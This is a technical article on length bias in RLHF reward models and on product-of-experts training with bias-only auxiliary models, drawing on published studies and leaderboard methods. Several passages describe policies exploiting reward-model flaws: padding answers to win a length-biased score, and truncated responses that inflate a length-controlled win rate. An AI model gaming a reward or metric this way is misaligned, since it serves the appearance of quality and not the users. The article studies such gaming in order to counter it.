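# Product-of-experts and bias-only auxiliary models in reward learning

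## Reward models, shallow cues and the idea of a bias-only model

A reward model is a neural network that gives a prompt and a response a single score meant to reflect human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. Reward models often pick up shallow cues along with real quality. Length is the most studied of these cues, and a reward model with *length bias* scores longer responses higher than their quality warrants. One remedy pairs the reward model during training with a second model, deliberately limited so that it can capture little except the cue. Developers then discard this *bias-only model* and keep the full-capacity reward model, here called the *main model*.

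### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The labels can come from different sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) uses three open datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply under a helpful instruction and another under an unhelpful one, so nobody compared the two.

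None of these sources gives a response a score, so the score has to come out of the comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

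The *score difference*, Δ, is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. Training minimises the average of −log σ(Δ) over all pairs. A score difference of 0 gives each response a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A difference of 2 gives the preferred response a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a difference of −2 gives a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss in Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each pair influences the model in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. The bias-only method relies on the fact that pairs the model already gets confidently right have very little influence.

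The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change it, and many scoring functions can fit the same comparisons. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data can therefore leave a shallow, spurious feature indistinguishable from one that matters.

### Policy optimisation and the KL penalty

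Developers next freeze the reward model and train a language model against it. This language model is the *policy*, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. Training tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

(average r(x, y) over the policy's own responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point, and KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

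KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree on the probability of every response. It grows as the policy puts weight on responses that are rare under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

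Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) only approximate the maximum, but the maximum itself has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its score, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The policy therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, while accuracy on preference pairs depends only on their order.

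### How a word counter passes the test

Suppose people ask how to reset a router, and labellers compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs they prefer the longer answer, often because it includes a step that the shorter one omits. A scorer that only counts words then agrees with the labellers on those 60 pairs. It will do about as well on held-out pairs from the same source, because labellers prefer the longer answer about as often in those pairs. Its accuracy can look like a modest ability to judge answers.

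Suppose a policy is optimised for word count, and the reference model is equally likely to produce two answers that give the same instructions, one in 100 words and the other padded to 200 with courtesies and repetition. If the score is the word count divided by 100, the padded answer scores higher by 1. By the formula above, the optimised policy is e^(1/β) times as likely to produce the padded answer as the short one, which is about 7 times at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The policy makes padding common even though no labeller asked for it. Accuracy on the held-out pairs could not reveal this fault because those pairs contained little padding.

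In causal terms, the preference label depends on both the quality and the length of a response, since some labellers take a long answer for a thorough one. Length and quality also correlate, because a fuller answer needs more words. The reward model receives only the text and the label, so it can lower its loss by relying on either quality or length. Shen and colleagues draw a causal diagram with length as a confounder to explain how a learned reward can look near-perfect on held-out pairs and still steer a policy badly. The test pairs contain the same shortcut as the training pairs, but the shortcut fails once the distribution of responses shifts, which policy optimisation causes by design.

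Length and quality can be very closely correlated. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubric-based and preference-based evaluation. Among its machine-written outputs, the longer output was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, and human judges preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. A reward model cannot learn from such pairs whether length or quality earned the label. *JudgmentBench* also reversed the length order and asked returning annotators to judge again, but this did not isolate a pure length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change its quality.

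A preference for longer responses is not always a mistake. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses from two language models. Users cared most about accuracy, but they also cared about style, and they differed in their taste for features such as length and tables. A reward model that ignored length would misrepresent some of these users' preferences. The aim is to remove only the excess influence of length on the reward, which is harder than removing all of it.

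### How strong the length cue is

Singhal and colleagues measured how often the preferred response in each dataset was the longer one, and found a mild bias toward longer responses. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and ran PPO against it.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
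| Correlation of score with length, among eight responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean response length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the reward model beat the rule "pick the longer response" by only about six points. Its scores tracked length closely, and PPO more than doubled the length of responses. The last row comes from sorting responses into 20-token length bands and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it barely rose. The share is larger on Stack partly because answers there started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

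Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO without a learned reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. Automated judges preferred the resulting responses to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for PPO with the learned reward models. The judges may themselves be biased toward length, as Singhal and colleagues concede, but when the longest of eight responses from the starting model was used instead, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT.

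A tilt of a few points toward longer responses grew into a correlation of 0.72 because length was easier for the reward models to learn than much of the rest of the preference data. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference within each training pair across epochs. Most differences stayed near zero, which means that the models had learned little from those pairs. Where the difference was large, the longer response usually scored higher, including in pairs that the models ranked wrongly.

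Balancing the data by length only partly helped. The same researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often for each size of length gap. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09, but accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Developers have since curated preference data with length in mind, but the bias remains. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on the RM-Bench benchmark for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, even though the paper describes the training data as free of any explicit preference for length.

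In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five models showed a statistically significant bias, but in different directions. The oldest, built on the small language model DeBERTa, favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones penalised verbosity so heavily that they preferred concise wrong answers to verbose right ones. Fein and colleagues trace this *overcorrection* to data that developers had curated to counter length bias.

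Their correlations between score and length show how much depends on the way one measures:

| Reward model | RewardBench2, all prompts pooled | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K mathematics, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

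The pooled figures do not measure bias alone, because they mix prompts that call for long answers with prompts that do not. They also use rank correlation, while the other columns use linear correlation. The within-prompt figures are closer to what a policy exploits, since the policy selects among responses to the same prompt. In those figures, the newer models show only a weak association between reward and length, and its sign varies.

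Results from policies trained against current reward models are consistent with this. Lamparth and colleagues ran 600 steps of GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B with no length penalty, and mean response length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. Their 256-token cap on responses during training left limited room for growth, but the increase is still far smaller than the doubling on WebGPT. Response length also depends on the training prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 668 tokens. The average was 400 after training against a reward model on mathematics prompts and 729 after training on chat prompts. The evaluation controlled for length, so the gains on open-ended tasks did not come from length alone.

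### Let a limited model explain the cue

The bias-only method changes what the main model learns from the preference data without changing the data. Developers first train a bias-only model, which can capture little beyond length, to predict the preference labels. They then train the main model on the sum of its own score difference and the bias-only model's. This amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising, hence the name *product of experts*. When the longer response won, the bias-only model already predicts the label, so the loss is small and the example does little to teach the main model the length cue. The loss is large when the shorter response won, and reducing it requires features other than length. The main model therefore learns from the *residual*, the part of the preference signal that the bias-only model does not explain. After training, developers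 drop the bias-only model and use the main model alone to score responses for the policy.

### From products of experts to reward models

Geoffrey Hinton introduced products of experts in 2002 as a way to combine several simpler probability models into one good model, which would then be used as a whole. In 2019, researchers in language understanding used the method to combine a model with a second one that they planned to discard.

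He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, studied the task of deciding whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often just negated the original, so a classifier could predict "contradiction" from the word "not" without comparing the sentences. He, Zha and Wang fitted a classifier to such insufficient features, froze it, and fitted a second classifier to what the first left unexplained. They did not delete the cue from the input because words that carry a bias also carry meaning, and the problem is how those words relate to the label.

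Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, independently developed the same two-stage method and applied it beyond text. For questions about images, their bias-only model took only the question as input, so it could learn only which answers are typical of which questions. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at once and prevented the bias-only model's own loss from changing any parameters the two models shared.

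Shen and colleagues applied joint training to reward models in 2023, with length as the cue and a small language model as the bias-only expert. This setting differs from sentence-pair classification because the policy keeps producing new responses and drifts towards any flaw that the reward model still rewards. The test set for a sentence-pair classifier is fixed, and researchers can build one in which the cue no longer works.

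## Choosing and building the bias-only model

The main model gets little training signal to learn whatever the bias-only model already predicts well. A bias-only model that is too weak therefore leaves length bias in the main model, while one that is too strong keeps the main model from learning to recognize genuine quality. Developers can restrict the bias-only model by giving it only a few measured features, hiding part of its input, making the network small, or damaging the text before the network processes it.

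### Measured features

A bias-only model for length can have a single parameter, c. Its score difference is c when the preferred response is longer, −c when it is shorter and 0 when the lengths are equal, so ten extra words have the same effect as five hundred. The value of c that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is the log-odds that the longer response wins. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT pairs, the longer response won 55.7% of the time, so c = log(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23. On RLCD, where it won 63.1% of the time, c = 0.54.

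A logistic model on several counts can express more:

Δb = w₁ · (difference in length) + w₂ · (difference in headings) + w₃ · (difference in lists) + w₄ · (difference in bold phrases)

Δb is the bias-only model's score difference, and the weights are learned from the preference labels. The formula has no constant term, so Δb is zero when the two responses match on every count, and it changes sign when they swap places.

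The scale of the length feature matters because the raw difference in tokens is the same for 40 against 20 as for 520 against 500. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.33 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. For modest gaps, this ratio is close to half the difference in log length, since (a − b) / (a + b) = tanh(½ · log(a / b)). A small network that receives only the length, as in the debiasing method FiMi-RM, can fit a more irregular curve.

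A feature model misses any cue that its designers didn't think to measure, so the feature lists tend to grow. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-level sentiment rating to the original features. LMArena concedes that positive sentiment may correlate with the quality of an answer.

Length has the same problem, because a length-only model cannot separate information from padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a response's win rate into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers correctness, toxicity and consistency, and is independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. The paper's experiments indicate that length affects automated preferences through information mass. In the router example, a length-only model would give every longer answer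 a probability of 0.6, whether it adds a step or just courtesies.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Two well-known leaderboards fit feature models of this kind. AlpacaEval compares a language model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo judges each pair, and the average probability it gives to the evaluated model is that model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

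P(m beats b on instruction x) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The θ terms stand for the overall strength of the evaluated model m and the baseline b. The weight φ, which is fit separately for each evaluated model, measures how much length matters. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in the length gap counts for less. The last term allows for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

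After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions. The result still behaves as a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

To see how easily developers could inflate the metric, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

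| Model | Raw win rate, to the nearest 1%: concise / standard / verbose | Length-controlled: concise / standard / verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (also the baseline) | 23 / 50 / 64 | 42 / 50 / 52 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9 / 16 / 24 | 18 / 25 / 30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 / 18 / 25 | 23 / 24 / 23 |

Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remained, as the results for Claude 2.1 show. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

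One possible reason is a shortage of suitable data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs some long and some short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Preference data can have the same problem. In *JudgmentBench*, the longer output was almost always the better one.

Dubois and colleagues also had to prevent models from gaming the method with truncated responses. In a test, they cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to short length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A small penalty on the length coefficient φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, because the regression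 then attributed poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length.

Two-stage training has the opposite priority because developers fit the bias-only model first, with no competing term for quality, and the main model learns only what remains. The bias-only model therefore absorbs any differences in quality that correlate with length. Developers who know which language model wrote each response could reduce this problem by adding terms for model strength to the first regression, as the leaderboards do, and keeping only the style weights.

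### Style control on Arena

LMSYS fits a similar regression to human votes. The standard Arena ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength coefficient per language model. Style control adds differences in length and in the numbers of Markdown headings, lists and bold elements. The ranking then uses only the strength coefficients. The fitted style coefficients were:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
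|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, a response that is one unit longer on the rescaled length feature has a σ(0.249) = 0.56 probability of being preferred. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists, because responses with more lists also tend to be longer. A bias-only model built to capture lists alone would therefore also capture some of the effect of length, including any quality that correlates with length.

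The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A response that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression does not show how much of its success is due to length.

The effect of style also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard returned to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects in search than in chat. A bias-only model fitted to chat data may therefore be wrong for search or code. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for cues outside the text. One accounts for an advantage for the response on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation.

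AlpacaEval's length control and Arena's style control correct evaluations by producing an adjusted figure for each language model. Neither method trains a reward model that could score a new response. Dubois and colleagues suggest their correction could be useful in RLHF but leave this to future work. Arena does train a reward model for its AutoEval rankings, which went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena trains it on millions of human votes, then applies the usual ranking method to votes generated by the reward model, so any style control in the ranking comes after reward training. To use the same idea during reward training, developers would replace the strength terms with the main model's score difference and keep the style terms as the bias-only model.

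### Hiding the prompt

A scorer that receives the response but not the prompt can learn any pattern in the response that predicts the label, including tone, vocabulary and layout, so it needs no list of cues. The approach comes from sentence-pair classification, where the bias-only model receives only the second sentence. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) report in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* that such a classifier reached 54% accuracy on a three-way task where guessing gives 33%.

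The second sentence alone should give no information about whether the first one entails it, so nearly all of the accuracy above 33% reflects bias. A response without its prompt, however, does give information about its quality. A false statement about history, a mistake in a calculation or an incoherent paragraph is a flaw under almost any prompt. A response-only scorer can learn to recognise these flaws, and in a product of experts the main model would then get less training signal for learning them. The scorer misses only what depends on the match between prompt and response, such as whether the response answers the question or follows the requested format. It is therefore a poor model of length bias alone.

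Hiding the response instead of the prompt would achieve nothing, because a prompt-only scorer gives both responses the same score and the two scores cancel in the Bradley-Terry difference. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) uses a prompt-only component for a different purpose. It adds a linear layer at the last token of the prompt, trains it to predict the average reward of the responses to that prompt, and subtracts this prediction from the reward. The aim is to stop a reward model that has learned to reward a format, such as the academic paper, from also rewarding it when the prompt asks for something else. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase, an ordinary reward model scored a technical article slightly above an advertisement (−3.01 against −3.15). The version trained with the extra layer scored the advertisement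 higher (−4.19 against −5.76). Subtracting the same number from both scores cannot reverse their order, so the change must come from the effect of the extra loss on the reward model itself.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, estimate how much of a reward model's preference does not depend on the prompt. They took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, and replaced the prompts in its training data with other prompts from the same dataset. The score differences stayed centred on their original values. Ordinary training allows this because most response pairs occur with only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss on each pair without using the prompt.

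They split each score difference into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part, Δfree, which depends only on the two responses. They choose Δfree so that

average over prompts x of σ(Δ(x, y₁, y₂) − Δfree(y₁, y₂)) = ½

Subtracting Δfree from the score difference makes the reward model's probability of preferring either response average to ½ across possible prompts. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced both responses. Suppose a pair could have come from two equally likely prompts, and the score differences under them are 3 and 1. Then Δfree is 2, since σ(1) and σ(−1) average to ½. If the differences are 3 and −3, Δfree is 0, and the preference depends entirely on the prompt. The average probability falls steadily as Δfree rises, so a binary search can find Δfree without another neural network.

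Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part to select training pairs, not as a partner in a product of experts. In each training step, they update the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free difference and return the other pairs to the pool for later. They treat a large prompt-free difference as prejudice, such as length bias, but it can also reflect sound judgement. If one response contains a plain factual error, a good reward model should prefer the other under every prompt that fits both.

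### Limiting the network's capacity

A small network can stand in for a named cue when developers do not know which cues the data contain. Clark and colleagues call their version a mixed-capacity ensemble. They assume that shallow patterns are more likely than complex ones to be quirks of a dataset, and they train a small and a large network together so that the small one captures the shallow patterns. Written for preference pairs, their loss would be

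−log σ(Δlarge + Δsmall) − 0.2 · log σ(Δsmall)

The first term trains the sum of the two score differences. The second trains the small network to predict the label by itself, so the loss is lowest when the small network captures the simple patterns. Clark and colleagues also try to make the two networks independent given the label. They refit each network's last layer separately to predict the label as well as possible. If both networks then carry the same information, their sum counts it twice and predicts badly, so training tends to remove it from one of them. At test time, Clark and colleagues use the large network.

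They compared this with ordinary training and with a bias-only model hand-built for the known cue. Each cell below shows accuracy on examples where the cue misleads, followed by accuracy on ordinary test data.

| Task | No debiasing | Mixed capacity | Hand-built bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA-CP) | 57.7 / 77.0 | 68.4 / 74.0 | 70.3 / 70.8 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI Hard) | 75.6 / 84.3 | 77.6 / 83.3 | 79.8 / 76.9 |
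| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4 / 90.7 | 80.0 / 90.1 | 87.7 / 78.4 |

The hand-built model counteracted the cue better in all three tasks, but it also caused a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary data. Clark and colleagues suggest that the mixed-capacity ensemble may remove only part of the bias. The independence step helped greatly on questions about images, where accuracy without it was 59.1%, but it made little difference on MNLI Hard and slightly reduced accuracy on the animal images.

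Some variants that Clark and colleagues tried failed in ways that could also affect reward modelling. In one, they trained the small network first, froze it, and then trained the large one alongside it. This always worked poorly, and sometimes the large network ended close to chance. They think that the small networks, trained alone, learned far more than the bias, so the large network avoided valid ways of doing the task. On the animal images, the small network could reach about 81% accuracy alone. Using the same network in both roles often gave worse results than no debiasing. For sentence pairs, even the third layer of the language model BERT was unsuitable as the small network, possibly because it was too powerful.

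A small language model trained on preference labels may therefore learn cues other than length. It may learn to recognise refusals, empty answers and replies in the wrong language, which are easy to detect and often deserve a low score. It may also miss a cue that takes more capacity to detect, such as flattery adapted to the user's opinions. Clark and colleagues met a mild form of the first problem with questions beginning "How many", where a shallow rule correctly implies that the answer is a number. They let the small network rule out very unlikely answers at test time, but a reward model that scores free text has no fixed list of answers to rule out.

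### Corrupting the input

Developers can also train the bias-only model on responses stripped of most of their meaning. If they replace every word with the same placeholder but keep line breaks and Markdown, the model can learn length, paragraphing and list structure without anyone defining each feature. It will miss cues in the wording, such as flattery, and it may learn some signals of real quality, since a well-organised answer often has a recognisable layout.

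Shuffling the words in a response preserves its vocabulary but destroys most of its grammar. A model trained on shuffled responses can learn that responses with enthusiastic words or technical terms tend to be preferred. It can also learn useful content. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a model that also receives the prompt can reward the word "Canberra", which is still present after shuffling.

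Earlier debiasing work used related methods. In 2019, Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model for reading comprehension from TF-IDF scores, which give a word more weight when it is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. This captured the habit of choosing sentences that share words with the question. In 2020, they used a modified bag-of-words model as the small network for sentence pairs. To find animal photographs with misleading backgrounds, they trained a classifier on patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A patch that small may show grass or snow, but may also show fur or scales, which are legitimate evidence about the animal. The length expert that Shen and colleagues built in 2023 was a small language model with added noise, which combined limited capacity with corruption.

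When length is the only concern, a feature model is usually the safer choice because developers know exactly what it can represent. Its weakness is that it covers a narrow range of cues. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticises earlier methods for targeting a single bias or modelling only simple linear correlations. Models that process text cover more cues, but developers have to test them to find out what else they have learned.

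### Human labels or a reward model's scores

Developers also have to choose whether the bias-only model should predict human labels or the scores of a trained reward model. A model fitted to human labels minimises the average of −log σ(Δb) and estimates how well the cue predicts which response people prefer. A model fitted to a reward model's scores minimises something like the average of (r(x, y) − b(x, y))² and estimates how strongly that reward model already depends on the cue.

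A bias-only model fitted to human labels can differ greatly from one fitted to the reward model's scores. On WebGPT, a length-only model fitted to the labels would predict a preference probability close to 0.5 on most pairs. The reward model's scores, however, had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so a linear fit on length would account for about half of their variance among responses to the same prompt (0.72² = 0.52). Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise verbosity, and a bias-only model fitted to those models' scores could have a negative weight on length even where labellers prefer longer answers.

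A product of experts needs a bias-only model fitted to labels. The product's loss compares the summed score difference with a human label, so the bias-only model must contribute the log-odds of that label given the cue. A bias-only model fitted to reward scores inherits their scale and any overconfidence. It is better suited to correcting an existing reward model by subtraction, as Wang and colleagues do with their prompt term. It also needs no new labels, so developers can refit it as the policy's responses change.

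A bias-only model can also be trained to predict an automated judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval's length weight describes how length affects GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and human labellers may respond to length differently.

### Tests before use

If the longer response wins in 55.7% of held-out pairs, a length-only model whose score rises steadily with length should be about 55.7% accurate on them. Clearly higher accuracy means either that the relationship with length is not monotonic or that the model has access to something besides length. For a bias-only model that processes text, the full reward model's accuracy is a useful ceiling. It was 61.5% on WebGPT, so a bias-only model that reached 60% would leave the main model little to learn.

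Accuracy on the training pairs is less informative. Clark and colleagues noted in 2019 that the bias-only model and the main model learn from the same examples, so the bias-only model should not overfit them. If it has memorised labels, it will predict the labels of individual training pairs correctly for reasons unrelated to the cue. Simple feature models rarely memorise labels, but a language model can. Developers can guard against memorisation by splitting the data into five parts and predicting each part with a bias-only model trained on the other four.

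Length-matched pairs give a stricter test. When two responses have the same number of tokens, a length-only model must give each a probability of 0.5. A model that processes the text will usually favor one, but if it has learned only length, it should be right about half the time. With 1,000 matched pairs, its accuracy would then fall within about three percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests. An accuracy of 58% would show that the model has learned something other than length. If the bias-only model is meant to capture headings, lists and bold text as well, the pairs need to match on those features too.

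Pairs in which the cue favours the worse response are also useful for testing a bias-only model. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which the preferred response is concise and the rejected one is verbose. A good reward model should choose the concise response, while a length-only model that favours longer text should be wrong almost every time. If a bias-only model does well on these pairs, it is using the content of the responses.

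Calibration matters because the product of experts uses the bias-only model's probabilities, not just its choice of winner. When a calibrated model gives a response a 0.7 probability of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41, among pairs that differ in nothing else the main model can use. If an overconfident bias-only model gives the longer response a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.20, the main model has to contribute −1.79 to bring the sum to 0.41, where it fits the labels best. On its own, the main model would give the longer response a probability of only 0.14, whereas a calibrated bias-only model would have left it at 0.5. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore cause overcorrection, in which the main model learns to penalise length. An underconfident one leaves some length bias for the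 main model to learn.

Xiong and colleagues (2021) analyse this dependence for classifiers in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. Once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, the main model's out-of-distribution accuracy falls steadily as the error grows. When the bias-only model is overconfident, reducing its calibration error can improve the main model's accuracy both in and out of distribution. They therefore add a calibration stage between fitting the bias-only model and training the main one. On language inference and fact verification, this three-stage method consistently beat the two-stage one out of distribution. They did not test reward models, but the arithmetic above applies to any product of experts trained on labels.

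A simple way to calibrate is to divide every Δb by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out pairs. In the example, the constant would be 2.20 / 0.41, or about 5.4. Dividing keeps the score difference at zero for responses of equal length, which adding a constant would not.

Developers can edit responses to test whether a bias-only model depends on content, which may not be apparent from its accuracy. They can change a correct date to a wrong one, reverse a conclusion or swap one name for another, keeping the token count and formatting the same. A feature model's score cannot change, because its inputs are the same. If a text-based model's score falls after such edits, the model has learned something about correctness and will take that signal away from the main model. Developers should also make the opposite edit, adding padding or removing Markdown without changing the content,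 which should change the score. Fein and colleagues' mathematics answers can be used for both tests. Going by their average lengths, a length-only model should rank the verbose correct answer first, the incorrect answer second and the concise correct answer last.

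## Fitting the main reward model to what the bias-only model leaves unexplained

Because the product of experts only adds the two models' score differences, the ordinary reward-model loss needs just a small change.

### Multiplying two Bradley-Terry probabilities

For one preference pair, let Δm be the main model's score difference and Δb the bias-only model's. The main model gives the preferred response a probability of σ(Δm), and the bias-only model gives it σ(Δb). The product of experts multiplies these probabilities, does the same for the opposite outcome, and divides by the total so that the two results sum to 1:

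P = σ(Δm) · σ(Δb) / [ σ(Δm) · σ(Δb) + (1 − σ(Δm)) · (1 − σ(Δb)) ]

The odds σ(z) / (1 − σ(z)) equal e^z. The product therefore has odds of e^(Δm) · e^(Δb) = e^(Δm + Δb), which means that

P = σ(Δm + Δb)

For example, if the main model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.7 and the bias-only model gives it 0.6, the normalized product is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78. The training loss is the average of −log σ(Δm + Δb) over all pairs.

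*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ordinary reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. With a bias-only model, the product adds an offset to this regression, which is a known term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 rather than estimated. Because the bias-only model is frozen, developers can compute the offset, Δb, once for each pair and store it with the data.

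The offset determines what the main model converges to. As Xiong and colleagues note, the loss is lowest when the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true label probabilities divided by the bias-only model's. For preference pairs, this means

Δm = (true log-odds of the preference) − Δb

The main model learns this difference whether or not Δb is a good estimate of the bias.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses the same sum in robotics for another purpose. It has a given prior reward in place of the bias-only model, and a network learns a correction to that prior from preferences. It keeps the sum as its reward, so how the reward is divided between the two terms matters little, whereas the division matters a great deal in debiasing, which keeps only one of them.

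### How the product changes the gradient

For any parameter θ of the main model, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−(1 − σ(Δm + Δb)) · ∂Δm/∂θ

The first factor is the weight of the pair, which now depends on both models. The second factor is the same as in ordinary training. The table gives the weight for a main model that has not yet learned anything about the pair, and for one that already ranks it correctly with a score difference of 2.

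| Bias-only model | Weight at Δm = 0 | Weight at Δm = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right by 1.5 (Δb = 1.5) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Absent or undecided (Δb = 0) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Wrong by 1.5 (Δb = −1.5) | 0.82 | 0.38 |

At the start of training, a pair that the bias-only model gets wrong has about four and a half times the weight of one that it gets right. The wrongly ranked pair also influences training for longer, because the main model must overcome the bias-only model's error before the loss becomes small.

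Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, analyse the same two-outcome loss and stress that the method depends on examples where the bias-only model is confident and wrong. They used a small language model as the bias-only model for sentence pairs and sorted 1,000 of its most confident errors by hand. In 46% of these errors, the model wrongly predicted contradiction, nearly always when the second sentence contained a negation. In 51%, it wrongly predicted entailment, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. Negation and word overlap are known shortcuts in that dataset, so the extra weight went to examples where a shortcut fails.

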